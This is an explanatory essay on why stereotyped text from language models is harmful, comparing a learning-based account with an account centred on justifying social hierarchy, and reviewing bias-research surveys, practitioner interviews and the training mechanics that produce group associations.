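# Why stereotyped text from language models matters: learned associations and the justification of social hierarchy

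## Two accounts of why stereotyped machine text is harmful

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often produce text that ties social groups to particular traits, jobs and roles. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) cites stories by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in which characters with female-sounding names were more often linked to family and looks and came across as less powerful than male characters. Newer models show the same tendency. *StereoTales* (2026) examined free-form output in several languages and found between 20 and 45 harmful associations per model, with larger models doing no better than smaller ones.

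It is less settled why stereotyped text counts as harmful. One view is that stereotyped text is a by-product of learning from human writing, and the harm lies in the mistakes and unequal treatment that result. Another is that stereotypes give people reasons to accept that some groups rank below others, and that repeating those reasons does damage even if nobody makes a decision based on the text.

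### How a language model comes to produce text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. It does this by assigning a probability to every word that could come next. In the book's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has a probability of 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". To produce text, the model picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and predicts again from the longer text.

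The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two broad stages in building such a model. In pre-training, developers feed it billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in its network. In post-training, they refine the model, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer. The model can therefore learn a tendency about who cleans offices without anyone writing a rule about it. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "The professor said that" followed by "he". A model that meets enough such sentences may come to link professors only with men, and a system built on it may then treat people unfairly.

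A link of this sort is an *association*: a statistical link in a model between a social group and a trait, role or evaluation. In the simplest case it is a gap between two probabilities, with first names standing in for groups:

p("cleaner" | "Maria worked at the office as a") > p("cleaner" | "Emily worked at the office as a")

The bar means "given". Nothing in the inequality explains why the gap exists, or passes judgement on either woman.

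### Stereotypes, hierarchies and two kinds of harm

A *stereotype* is a generalisation about a social group that many people in a society share, whether or not it flatters the group. The glossary of *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* (2025) gives much the same definition. Stereotypes are beliefs, while prejudice is a feeling towards a group and discrimination is an action against it. Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025) take this distinction from sociology in *A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*.

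Definitions of stereotyping differ on whether to include flattering generalisations. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which introduced bias tests in Spanish and Catalan, covers only negative ones. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) also includes positive and neutral ones, and lists the "model minority" myth as an example. The wider definition is safer, because praise can also keep a group in a low social position. For example, a teacher who thinks of a group as "good with their hands" may not think of sending its members to university.

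A more important disagreement is over whether stereotypes reinforce social hierarchies by definition. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of the models that score outputs during post-training, defines stereotypes as traits broadly associated with a group "in ways that reinforce existing social hierarchies". This definition leaves no room to investigate whether stereotypes have that effect, while the neutral definition does.

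A *social hierarchy* is a lasting arrangement that gives some groups more power, status and opportunity than others. Corvi and colleagues define it in nearly the same way. An *ideology*, as used here, is a shared set of beliefs that makes an existing arrangement seem natural or fair. People who have never thought about politics can still hold one, such as the belief that some families are simply not made for school.

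*The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, set out the standard division of harms into allocative and representational. *Allocative harm* occurs when a system distributes jobs, credit or other goods unfairly between groups. *Representational harm*, as paraphrased in *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), occurs when a system depicts some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist.

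A well-known example of allocative harm comes from Amazon. Weidinger and colleagues recount that the company tried to build a program to rank job applicants by their CVs, and found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women", as in "women's chess club". Engineers corrected for the word, but the program still favoured men because Amazon's past hiring had favoured them, and the company abandoned the project.

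*Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) gives the example of an applicant whom an algorithm labels a credit risk but still judges fit for a loan. The applicant gets the loan, so there is no allocative harm. But if the label is wrong and makes the applicant think less of themselves, it has still caused a representational harm.

### Maria, with and without a reason

Suppose someone asks a model for a short story set in an office, and the story includes one of these two invented sentences.

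> Sentence A: Maria was the office cleaner.
>
> Sentence B: Maria was the office cleaner, and the job suited her, because her people had always been better with their hands than with books.

Sentence A contains at least a trace of an association. Taken alone, it is hard to object to, since some office cleaners are called Maria. Any problem appears only across many outputs. If a user asks for a thousand such stories and Maria is the cleaner in most of them while Emily runs the department, the pattern is not due to chance. Weidinger and colleagues call this "distributional" stereotyping, meaning a pattern of individually harmless outputs, and contrast it with "pointwise" stereotyping, which a reader can spot in a single output.

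Sentence B is pointwise, and it also differs in kind from A because it gives a reason. "Because" makes Maria's job a consequence of her ancestry, "suited" presents it as a good match, and "always" makes the match permanent. The sentence leaves out wages, schools, visas and the manager who hired her.

*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of news passages that can bias readers, makes almost the same distinction. It counts a passage as stereotyping if it makes an unqualified generalisation or gives an explanation based on a group's nature rather than its conditions. Sentence B meets both criteria and sentence A meets neither. The benchmark's sample of stereotyping blames migrant children's poor results at school on a culture that does not value education. Its contrasting sample attributes children's difficulties at school to underfunded schools and poor access to early-years support.

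### The learning account

The view that the harm comes from what models absorb can be set out as an argument:

1. Developers train a language model to match the statistical patterns in a large body of human writing.
2. That writing links some social groups to some traits and roles more than others.
3. The model therefore acquires those links as associations, although nobody meant it to.
4. When people use the model, the associations lead to errors about individuals or to unequal treatment of groups.
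5. The harm of stereotyped text consists in those errors and that unequal treatment.

The conclusion is that stereotyped text is harmful when, and only when, it leads to errors or unequal treatment.

Weidinger and colleagues state the first four steps in full. They write that tracking patterns in language is "not negative per se" but becomes a problem when the patterns are unjust. They trace unjust patterns to the training text, which comes from societies where inequality was normal and to which some communities contributed far more than others. Training can also exaggerate a small skew in the data. A model that does very well on its training objective can therefore still do badly by any social standard.

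The evidence for step 3 has grown since. *StereoTales* found that harmful associations overlap heavily across different developers' models, which suggests that they come from shared data and post-training methods rather than accidents of a particular training run. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the filters that developers use to select "high-quality" text can exclude what groups write about themselves in favour of what outsiders write about them, and post-training can reduce a group to a single type. These effects can also arise without anyone intending them, so they fit the account, but they mean that text selection and post-training can contribute to stereotypes as well as the internet text itself.

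Step 5 is the most important step in the argument and the least defended. Without it, the argument shows that some stereotyped text is harmful but leaves open whether the rest is harmless. Weidinger and colleagues do not take this step, since they also count stereotyping as a representational harm. The step is more often a background assumption in papers that, as Blodgett and colleagues found, cite hiring decisions as a reason to study stereotypes but never measure those decisions.

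### The justification account

The rival view starts from society and reaches the model late:

1. Some social groups hold a low position in a lasting and unjust hierarchy.
2. Such a hierarchy is easier to maintain when people think it natural or deserved.
3. Stereotypes help people to think so, because they offer the group's supposed traits as the reason for its position.
4. A model that produces stereotyped text puts those reasons in front of readers again, and on a large scale.
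5. Helping to keep an unjust hierarchy in place is harmful, whether or not anyone can point to a decision that resulted.

The conclusion is that stereotyped text is harmful because it helps to keep a group's low position in place.

Step 3 has a long history outside computing. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, for example, described stereotypes of Black women as "ideological justification" for their oppression. Corvi and colleagues apply the idea to machines. They define a representational harm as the *entrenchment* of a harmful hierarchy in the world. This harm occurs when the system produces the text, whether any change in readers' beliefs comes then or later.

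One consequence is that a stereotype cannot be defended just by showing that it is accurate. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a study in which members of stereotyped groups probed models for harmful output, holds that stereotyping can do harm even when the trait it assigns is factually correct, because the repetition reinforces the hierarchy. Suppose most office cleaners in a city do come from Maria's community. Sentence A and the first half of sentence B then match the employment figures. The rest of B is an explanation that the figures don't support, because they record only who cleans offices, not whether those people would have been good with books.

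Chien and Danks doubt that associations are always objectionable. They argue that a system that depicts people with little education as less creditworthy may be describing the economy correctly, and that this description could help a government design better policy. Removing it could even do harm if people then receive loans without the support they need. This is a fair objection to any rule that treats every association as harmful. It has less force against the justification account, because the example resembles sentence A. The example would be much harder to defend if the system also depicted these borrowers as irresponsible by nature.

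Their more troublesome complaint is that much of the writing on representational harm places biased outputs next to social inequality without spelling out the causal link. Step 4 shows only that the reasons appear on readers' screens. The conclusion follows only if some readers also absorb those reasons, find existing beliefs confirmed by them, or at least see them so often that they stop noticing. Inspecting the text cannot establish this, because it is a claim about people. Corvi and colleagues avoid the difficulty by counting the production of the text as entrenchment in itself, but this makes the harm partly a matter of definition.

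The account is also less clear about sentence A than about B, because A gives no reason for the arrangement. But readers may supply their own, and a thousand sentences about a Maria with a mop could make the arrangement look natural even if none of them explains it. Supporters of the view could reasonably disagree about whether that amounts to justification or only habit.

### Where the two accounts compete

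"Learning account" and "justification account" are descriptive labels, not established terms. Many researchers hold parts of both, which is possible because the learning account mainly explains how stereotyped text arises, while the justification account mainly explains why it is bad. Sentence B could easily reflect something a model picked up from old novels without anyone intending it, and also give a reader one more reason to think that Maria is where she belongs.

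The two accounts conflict because step 5 of the learning account limits the harm to errors and unequal treatment. Four cases show how much their verdicts differ.

| Case | Learning account | Justification account |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence A appears once, in a story | No harm | Little or none |
| Maria is the cleaner in most of a thousand stories | Harm if someone relies on the pattern, for instance in career advice | Probably harm, if repetition makes the arrangement look normal |
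| Sentence B appears once, in a story nobody acts on | No harm | Harm, though one copy adds little |
| A hiring program ranks applicants called Maria lower and produces no text | Harm | Outside the account, which concerns what text conveys |

Each account also requires different measurements. To test for harm on the learning account, a researcher has to compare how often the model gives Maria the cleaning job and Emily the manager's, how often it is wrong about each group, and, most importantly, what happens to real applicants when an employer uses it. Sentences A and B count the same in a tally of jobs, but on the justification account the difference between them is the main thing to detect. The researcher therefore has to look for explanations as well as roles, and then find out whether those explanations change what people think of the group.

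The remedies differ too. If the harm lies in skewed associations, developers can rebalance the training data or adjust the model until it makes Maria the office manager as often as Emily, and employers can check decisions before they take effect. But a perfectly balanced model could still produce sentence B, with "her people" referring to a different group in each story. If the harm lies in the reason given for the job, the remedy is to change the reason, even if the job stays the same, as in "Maria was the office cleaner, because no school in the city would recognise her teaching diploma." That sentence associates Maria with cleaning as strongly as A and B do, so a test that only counts jobs would give all three the same score.

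## What researchers and practitioners say the harm is

Researchers who study bias in language systems rarely argue for either account at length. Most explain in a sentence or two why the problem matters, then present a method. Several reviewers have read many of these papers, recorded the reasons given and checked whether the methods fit them. Their counts are good evidence of how the field reasons, but they can't show whom stereotyped text harms or how badly, because a researcher who gives a poor reason may still have found a serious problem.

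### The reasons in 146 papers

Blodgett and colleagues carried out the best-known of these reviews in 2020. They looked for every paper on bias in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs that handle human language. They searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for "bias" and "fairness" in papers available before May 2020. They dropped papers that used the words in unrelated senses, such as media bias, and papers that used language tools to study prejudice in society. Then they followed citations in both directions and checked the leading conferences in neighbouring fields, which turned up nothing new. That left 146 papers, all on written text.

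For each paper, they recorded the harm the researchers gave as their motivation and the harm the paper's technique could measure or reduce. They sorted both into the same six categories, so any mismatch shows up as a difference between two columns. One paper could count in several rows.

| Category | Papers with this motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
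| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Allocative harms | 30 | 4 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

"Questionable correlations" are links between a system's behaviour and language typical of a group, as when a comment filter classifies a comment differently because it contains the word "gay". "Stereotyping" here means only negative generalisations.

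The row for allocative harms stands out because at least 26 of the 30 papers that cited such harms offered no way to measure or reduce them. The learning account depends on that measurement. Researchers did study differences in how well a system works for different groups, which fall under "other representational harms", but hardly anyone studied how a system affected who got a job or a loan.

### Papers with no moral concern

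Blodgett and colleagues found no apparent normative concern in 32% of the papers, meaning no suggestion that anything was bad or unfair for anyone. The complaint was usually about performance. One of their examples comes from Saunders and Byrne, who wrote in 2020 that too many of some gendered forms in the training data led to translation errors, and that sentences about men were translated better. A reader can guess why that might be unfair to women, but the same complaint could be made about badly translated sentences on any subject.

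Another 16% gave only a vague motivation or none. For instance, May and colleagues wrote in 2019 that biased systems were "scaling up social injustice", but did not say what the injustice was or how a language system added to it.

It is tempting to reply that some harms are too obvious to need explaining. Nobody expects a medical paper to argue that pain is bad. The trouble is that researchers were using one word for quite different problems. Blodgett and colleagues list three findings that all went by the name "racial bias":

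- Names common among African Americans sat closer to unpleasant words in a model's internal representation of language.
- Programs that rate the emotion in a sentence gave different scores when only the name changed.
- Filters for abusive posts rated tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive.

The findings about names concern how a system represents the people in a text, while the finding about tweets concerns how it treats the people who wrote them. Fixing one problem may not help with the other, and if a paper says only "racial bias", readers can't tell which problem its method addresses.

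### Why hiring keeps coming up

Sixteen percent of the papers named stereotyping as an immediate harm and added a more distant allocative harm, usually an effect on how CVs are filtered. Blodgett and colleagues describe these allocative effects as imagined because many of the papers used them to justify the research without measuring them.

The habit of locating the harm in later systems makes more sense given what the researchers were studying. The largest group of papers, 54 of the 146, dealt with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that stand for words inside a program. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. A researcher might find that "homemaker" sits nearer to "woman" than to "man", but the public never reads embeddings, so to call the association harmful, the researcher has to point to a later system that uses it. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this in *Man is to Computer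 Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), calling embeddings "blatantly sexist" and warning that they could carry biases into real-world systems. Pointing to later systems also lets researchers cite harms that nobody disputes, such as a lost job.

If the case against a stereotype rests on its effect in hiring, a test of the CV filter that finds no effect removes that case. A supporter of the learning account would accept that conclusion, but many of the researchers who cited hiring probably would not. Researchers also have less need to cite hiring when the system is a chatbot, since people read its output directly. Only 17 of the 146 papers in the survey dealt with language modelling or dialogue, so it describes a field that mostly studied components rather than text for readers.

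### Three recommendations

Blodgett and colleagues ended with advice for the field:

1. Draw on scholarship outside NLP about language and social hierarchies, and treat representational harms as harmful in their own right.
2. State why a system's behaviour is harmful, in what ways and to whom, along with the values behind that judgement.
3. Study how people in affected communities use language and live with these systems, and question the power that technologists have over them, including the power to decide that a system should exist at all.

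The advice to state one's reasons is the easiest to accept because it favours neither account. Treating representational harms as harmful in their own right is a bigger commitment, because it amounts to accepting the last step of the justification account.

The survey supports that step with work from other disciplines. Language labels social groups and passes on beliefs about them, and groups have often fought to change their labels, as in the campaign against calling immigrants "illegal". Blodgett and colleagues take these fights as evidence that language and hierarchy are closely tied. The fights show that people on both sides believe the words matter. They don't show whether a new word improves a group's standing, and the survey describes that improvement as a hope.

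Work on stereotyping had the best record of using outside scholarship. Researchers adapted a well-known psychological test of unconscious associations for use on embeddings, and looked for the "double bind", in which women who succeed at stereotypically male tasks come across as less likeable than equally successful men.

### One gap in performance, two readings

The survey's case study is about African-American English (AAE), a variety of English spoken mainly by Black people in the United States. Programs that label parts of speech, identify languages or analyze sentence structure make more mistakes on text with AAE features. Toxicity detectors, which look for abusive posts, rate such text as more offensive.

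An engineer can read this as an ordinary fault, caused by too little AAE in the training data, as might happen with medical notes, and remedied by adding more. The papers on sentence structure and parts of speech did little more than report the gap in performance. Two 2019 papers on toxicity detectors, one by Davidson and colleagues and one by Sap and colleagues, explained more about why it matters. High toxicity scores might lower people's opinion of AAE, get its speakers' posts removed more often and push speakers to change how they write.

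Blodgett and colleagues argue that even this leaves out most of what is wrong. Many people in the United States still regard AAE as bad English, although linguists have shown that it has its own grammar. This is a language ideology, a belief about a way of speaking that carries over to the speakers and helps make their low position look deserved. A detector that rates AAE as offensive repeats that judgement and renews the stigma. On the justification account, the gap in scores would be harmful even if no platform ever removed a post.

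The two readings lead to different fixes. Sap and colleagues found that annotators, the people who label examples for training, were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew it might be in African-American English (AAE). So some of the error comes from the labels, and training the detector on more tweets labeled the same way would teach it the same prejudice. The stigma reading also draws attention to decisions made before any data is collected. The survey retells a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about an Apple employee who was working on speech recognition for several English dialects and asked about AAE. The boss replied that "Apple products are for the premium market."

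The case study cites much research showing that this prejudice harms AAE speakers at school, when they look for housing, and in court, where people misunderstand or disbelieve their testimony. But it doesn't test whether toxicity scores add to readers' prejudice, and most platform users never see a score, only that a post is gone.

### Race as a label

Field, Waseem and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, examined how often NLP research dealt with race. They searched the ACL Anthology for "race", "racial" and "racism", found 165 papers, and kept 79. Of those they discarded, 37 used racism only as a category of abusive language, and 30 mentioned race only as background or as a topic for future work. They found no papers on race in machine translation or in programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, although Blodgett and colleagues had counted eight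 papers on bias in the first area and 20 in the second.

When researchers did study race, they mostly treated it as a fixed label with one correct value, often taken from the United States census. Eleven papers used lists of first names to stand for racial groups. The most popular list comes partly from a 1998 psychology experiment, which used names that introductory psychology students had judged more likely to belong to Black or to white Americans. Later researchers reused the names with little discussion of whether those students' guesses suited the new task. Such names can partly show how others see a person, but not how that person identifies. Tests that treat race and gender separately can also miss what happens to Black women in particular.

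Field and colleagues warn that a fixed label can make racial divisions look natural, when history and politics produced them. A researcher who uses such labels to measure stereotypes could then repeat one of the beliefs that justify the hierarchy. Field and colleagues don't show that reading the papers has led anyone to see race this way, and racial gaps would be hard to find without racial categories. They accept that census categories are sometimes appropriate, and object mainly to using them without asking who drew them up and why.

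Of 2,695 author affiliations at five major conferences in 2018, five were in Africa and 1,114 in North America. These figures are about geography rather than race, but they give some idea of whose view of harm gets into the literature.

### Has practice changed?

The closest follow-ups to the 2020 survey address related questions but don't sort new papers into the same six categories, so papers from before and after the survey can't be compared directly. Their findings are mostly discouraging.

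Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, examined 90 bias tests from 77 papers, all of which give a language model some text and study how it responds. In 11% of the tests, they couldn't tell what bias the researchers meant to study, and in 22% they couldn't tell how a good model should behave. One test asks a model to fill in the country in "People who came from ___ are pirates". It's unclear whether a fair model should rate every country as equally likely, since some, such as Austria, have no coast. The reviewers called the lack of clarity about bias disappointing, given how widely researchers had cited the 2020 survey. They also found that 68% of the tests examined only a general-purpose model, not any particular use of it.

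In the largest follow-up, *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) read 189 papers from ten years of leading AI conferences and found no working definition of bias in 155 of them (82%). Of these, 61 gave examples instead, and the other 94 treated bias purely as a mathematical quantity, such as the difference between the numbers of men and women in a set of search results. Only three papers gave a definition that explicitly referred to the 2020 survey, which by then had more than 1,400 citations.

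The 82% covers the whole decade, so it can't show whether researchers improved after 2020. The paper also gives conflicting counts of how many of the papers without a definition are recent, with 94 of 155 in its abstract and 74 of 136 in its introduction. Even by the lower count, many researchers still left bias undefined after the survey recommended defining it.

Ghosh and Wilson also found that the papers studied a narrow range of subjects. Gender appeared in 79.9% of them and race or ethnicity in 30.2%. The reason researchers gave most often for studying gender was that datasets with gender labels already existed. Blodgett and colleagues had feared roughly this, that the field would measure what was convenient instead of what was most worrying.

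*On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) gives a more hopeful figure, from a review of 20 papers from 2025 modelled on the 2020 survey. Bhandari judged that 75% of the papers defined bias concretely, but that only 45% reasoned clearly about why the bias is wrong. In 60%, the researchers were vague or silent about the people directly affected. The review began as university coursework, and its standard for a definition is generous. Its example of a good definition is a passage in which researchers explain that they compared a model's scores for British and Indian job interviews, which describes a method. That study did measure a step in hiring, though, which almost nobody was doing in 2020.

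Su Lin Blodgett co-wrote the 2020, 2021 and 2023 reviews, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. Ghosh, Wilson and Bhandari, who were outside that group, made similar complaints. Together, the reviews suggest that researchers may have become somewhat better at saying what they measure but are still poor at explaining why it is harmful.

The gap between measurement and harm also exists outside language research. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 computing papers, found in a search that ran to August 2023. It linked 25.0% of the measures to allocative harm and 13.1% to representational harm. None of the measures of representational harm examined how people interact with a system's output. One set was supposed to capture the reinforcement of social hierarchies, but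 counted which groups received more errors or fewer benefits, much as a measure of allocative harm would. Such counts could reveal a hierarchy in the results, but not whether anyone had come to think it fair.

In the whole collection, Rismani and colleagues found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component, such as a model or dataset, to a harm that users experienced. This gap affects both accounts, since a score for biased associations does not show whether the bias led to an applicant's rejection or changed a reader's opinion.

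### The people who have to run the tests

Companies that sell chatbots and search engines employ people to check these products for representational harms. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 such practitioners between June and August 2024 to learn whether they used the datasets, benchmarks and other instruments that researchers publish. Half of the practitioners worked at large technology companies, and the rest at start-ups, large firms in other industries and a non-profit.

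The 12 practitioners mostly did not use the instruments. No instrument had more than two users among them, and everyone could recall deciding against one. Their main doubt was about validity, or whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to. One practitioner opened a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of the examples merely contained gender words. Half were uneasy about using public test data at all, because a model may have seen the answers during training.

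Everyone had also rejected instruments for being too general. A list of racial stereotypes may have little to do with the mistakes a particular workplace assistant makes, so many teams wrote their own tests. Others couldn't interpret the results. One said "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem. A likely cause is that only 26.9% of the measures Rismani and colleagues collected came with an explicit criterion for judging the result.

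Some obstacles were unrelated to quality. Security rules prevented practitioners from sending customers' data to outside tools, licences barred them from using certain datasets, and some had no time to search for an instrument that probably existed.

Twelve interviews can't show how common these difficulties are, and Harvey and colleagues don't claim they do. Their 73 cold emails led to one interview, and they suspect that people who had run into trouble were more willing to talk. The interviews are better evidence of which kinds of difficulty exist, since the researchers continued until several participants in a row raised nothing new.

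Several practitioners said they had little incentive to measure representational harms, especially compared with poor quality of service. Some also put off measuring any harm they had no clear way to fix because, as one said, "You only have so many hours in a week". This is sensible for a busy team, but it makes the harm described by the justification account less likely to be measured. A company that finds its CV filter marking women down can retrain the filter and check the new scores, but it has no comparable way to check whether its chatbot has made a group's low position look more deserved.

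## How language models pick up group associations without anyone intending it

A company can end up with a chatbot that repeats stereotypes even if nobody there believes them or wants them in the product. This happens in large part because developers train language models to match their training text. People also shape that text before training starts, and developers keep changing the model afterwards. Some experiments suggest that a model can form a bias about a group that never appeared in its training text.

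### What training aims for

Pre-training lowers a number called the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word:

loss = average of −log p(word | context)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and the average covers every word in the training text. A word with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61, so confident mistakes increase the loss much more.

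Suppose the text contains 1,000 sentences that begin "The nurse said that", and the next word is "she" in 900 of them and "he" in the other 100. If the model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" the rest, its average loss on that word is:

loss = −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

| Probability of "she" (q) | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.47 |

The loss is lowest where the slope of this curve is zero, which happens when 0.9/q = 0.1/(1 − q), so q = 0.9. A model that gave each pronoun a probability of 0.5 would have more than twice that loss, so training moves the model away from equal probabilities and towards the proportions in the text.

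The same is true for any context and any set of words. The loss equals the unpredictability of the text plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Real models get close to the minimum loss but don't reach it. Most long contexts occur once or never, so a model has to generalise from similar ones, and what it learns from sentences about nurses may carry over to sentences about midwives.

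This process applies to more than pronouns. If writers often follow "Most nurses are women because" with a remark about women's caring nature, a model can reduce its loss by continuing the sentence in the same way. It can therefore learn ready-made justifications the same way it learns associations.

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias*, uses a program much simpler than a language model to show how a stereotype can operate without anyone writing it down. The program classifies people as good or bad with computers using only their age. For each new person, it finds the five people nearest in age among those whom someone has already labelled, and assigns the label that most of the five have. If most of the older people in the data are labelled bad with computers, an older newcomer gets that label too.

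The code calculates distances and contains no rule about old people, yet the program behaves as if it had one. Johnson calls such biases "truly implicit". The same method can tell skis from snowboards by their length and width, so someone who searched the code for prejudice would find none.

### How 0.9 can become 1

A trained model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a separate procedure then picks the word. Suppose that in stories about a nurse, the model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" a probability of 0.1. If the procedure draws at random according to those probabilities, about 900 of 1,000 stories will say "she". If it always picks the most likely word, all 1,000 will, and the stories will include no male nurses.

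Most systems do something in between, using a setting called *temperature*. Each probability is raised to the power of 1/temperature, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower temperatures favour the likelier words. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), a study of an open model called Olmo-3-7B-SFT, used a temperature of 0.6, the value on the model's official information page. At that setting, a probability of 0.9 becomes about 0.975, and the number of male nurses falls from 100 in 1,000 to about 25.

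Developers generally lower the temperature to make text more coherent. The effect on nurses is a by-product, although anyone who knows the formula can predict it.

### The world, the text and the model

If nine in ten nurses in a country are women, a model that refers to nurses there as "she" nine times in ten matches the real proportion. But the training loss measures only how well the model predicts its training text, which may differ from the world in several ways.

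Johnson describes three ways the data in the computer example could have become skewed. The programmer might have collected it at a library on the day when teenagers were teaching care home residents to use social media. The person labelling the data might have been prejudiced and marked capable old people as bad with computers. Or old people might really be worse with computers on average, in which case even careful sampling and labelling would reproduce the pattern. Even then, the difference would not have to reflect old people's nature, since it could result from discrimination.

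People also leave out of text what seems obvious and mention what seems unusual, a pattern linguists call *reporting bias*. *Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) gives the standard example that "green banana" tends to be more frequent in text than "yellow banana". It also shows two photo captions from an existing dataset, one describing "a little girl" and the other "an Asian girl", presumably because the caption writer thought of white as the default.

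One analysis covered 20 billion words of English-language online news. The word "Asian" came before "woman" in 0.13% of cases and before "man" in 0.046%, a nearly threefold difference. "Black woman" was more than three times as common as "white woman", although white people far outnumber Black people in the United States, where most of the news came from. Compared with census figures, larger groups tended to get more mentions (a rank correlation of 0.67), but not in proportion to their size.

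Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez added words such as "Asian" or "lesbian" to ordinary sentences and measured how much harder or easier the sentences became for six language models to predict. Mentions of race or queerness generally fitted better in sentences about women, especially in sentences about Asian women. The researchers suggest that constantly pointing out a group's difference may make the group seem strange, but they did not test this on readers.

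Reporting bias can work against a stereotype as well as for it. Writers who assume that nurses are women have more reason to write "male nurse" than "female nurse". English pronouns are harder to leave out, so these writers will still often call a nurse "she". A model trained on their work could link nurses with "male" in one construction and with "she" in another, and a test of only one would be misleading.

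People may also exaggerate a real difference before any program sees the data. Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, use an existing formula for this. It compares how common a trait is in a group with how common it is among everyone else:

R = p(trait | group) / p(trait | everyone else)

The formula multiplies the true share of the group with the trait by R raised to a power ρ, does the same for the share without the trait, using that share's own R, and rescales the two results to add up to 1. Suppose 10% of a group and 5% of everyone else have the trait, so that R is 2. The difference between the groups is real, but if ρ is also 2, the perceived share in the group is 33%, more than three times the true share.

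Abbasi and colleagues show mathematically how data distorted by stereotyping can change the output of common prediction methods, which connects stereotyping to allocative harm. Their tests used synthetic data, so they can't show how large the distortion is in practice. The researchers also hold that stereotypes are harmful even when they don't lead to allocative harm.

### Does the model exaggerate the text?

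To test whether a model exaggerates its training text, researchers need access to that text, which most companies keep secret. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used OLMo 7B, an open model whose developer also released its training data, Dolma, a collection of about three trillion word pieces. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the job title. Only 28 occupations leaned female, most strongly "homemaker", at 84.8%. For most occupations, women's share was lower in the text than in United States labour statistics.

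They then had three versions of the model write more than three million long-form responses about these occupations. They gave the pre-trained version unfinished statements to continue, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", and asked the two post-trained versions questions. The pre-trained version closely followed the proportions in the training text, but mentioned women slightly less often than that text did. The post-trained versions mentioned women more often, but the stereotyped pattern of who does which job persisted.

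Different settings for picking words, including a temperature of 0.7, made little difference to the pre-trained version. So the sharpening in the nurse example may be smaller in practice, at least when the model doesn't always pick the most likely word.

The study measures amplification by subtracting the female share in the training text from the female share in the model's texts for each occupation, then averaging across all occupations. The average works well for detecting an overall drop in the share of women, but it is a poor measure of exaggerated stereotypes. If nurses went from 90% to 100% female and mechanics from 10% to 0%, the two changes would cancel out and the average would be zero. Besides this average, Thaler and colleagues report correlations and results by sector.

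Counting words that share a sentence is also a rough method, since "she" in a sentence about a plumber may be the customer.

### Changing the training text

Researchers can test whether training text causes a model's associations by changing the text and seeing whether the associations change too. This gives better evidence than a resemblance between the model and the text, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij, 2021) was an early study of this kind.

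They started by typing unfinished questions such as "Why are Asian parents so" into Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and recording the suggested endings. This gave them about 2,000 stereotypes of 274 groups. They put the same questions to BERT and several other models of the time, and looked for the stereotypes among each model's 200 likeliest answers. To avoid rewarding words that suit any group, they ranked the answers by:

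log [ p(word | question naming the group) / p(word | same question with the group hidden) ]

For the question "Why are old people so bad with", this correction removed "math" and "money" from the top four answers and added "technology". The ratio in brackets is close to the R that Abbasi and colleagues use, since both measure what sets a group apart, not just what is common in it.

Choenni and colleagues then trained the models further on news articles. The stereotypes and emotional tone in the models' answers shifted quickly, which is fairly direct evidence that text can change a model's associations.

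They called stereotypical thinking "a natural side-effect of learning", drawing on a psychologist's argument that people form such associations based on how often they encounter them. They did not consider it harmless, and warned that a model's choice of words could influence its audience and spread the stereotypes, though their experiments did not test this effect on readers.

The stereotypes a system produces depend on its developers' choices as well as on society. Google had turned off suggestions for groups that people often target, and none of the three search engines completed the questions about LGBTQ+ people with a stereotype. But RoBERTa, one of the models in the study, described homosexuals as "filthy" and "indecent". The search companies had evidently decided what to show, while RoBERTa's developers had not blocked those words.

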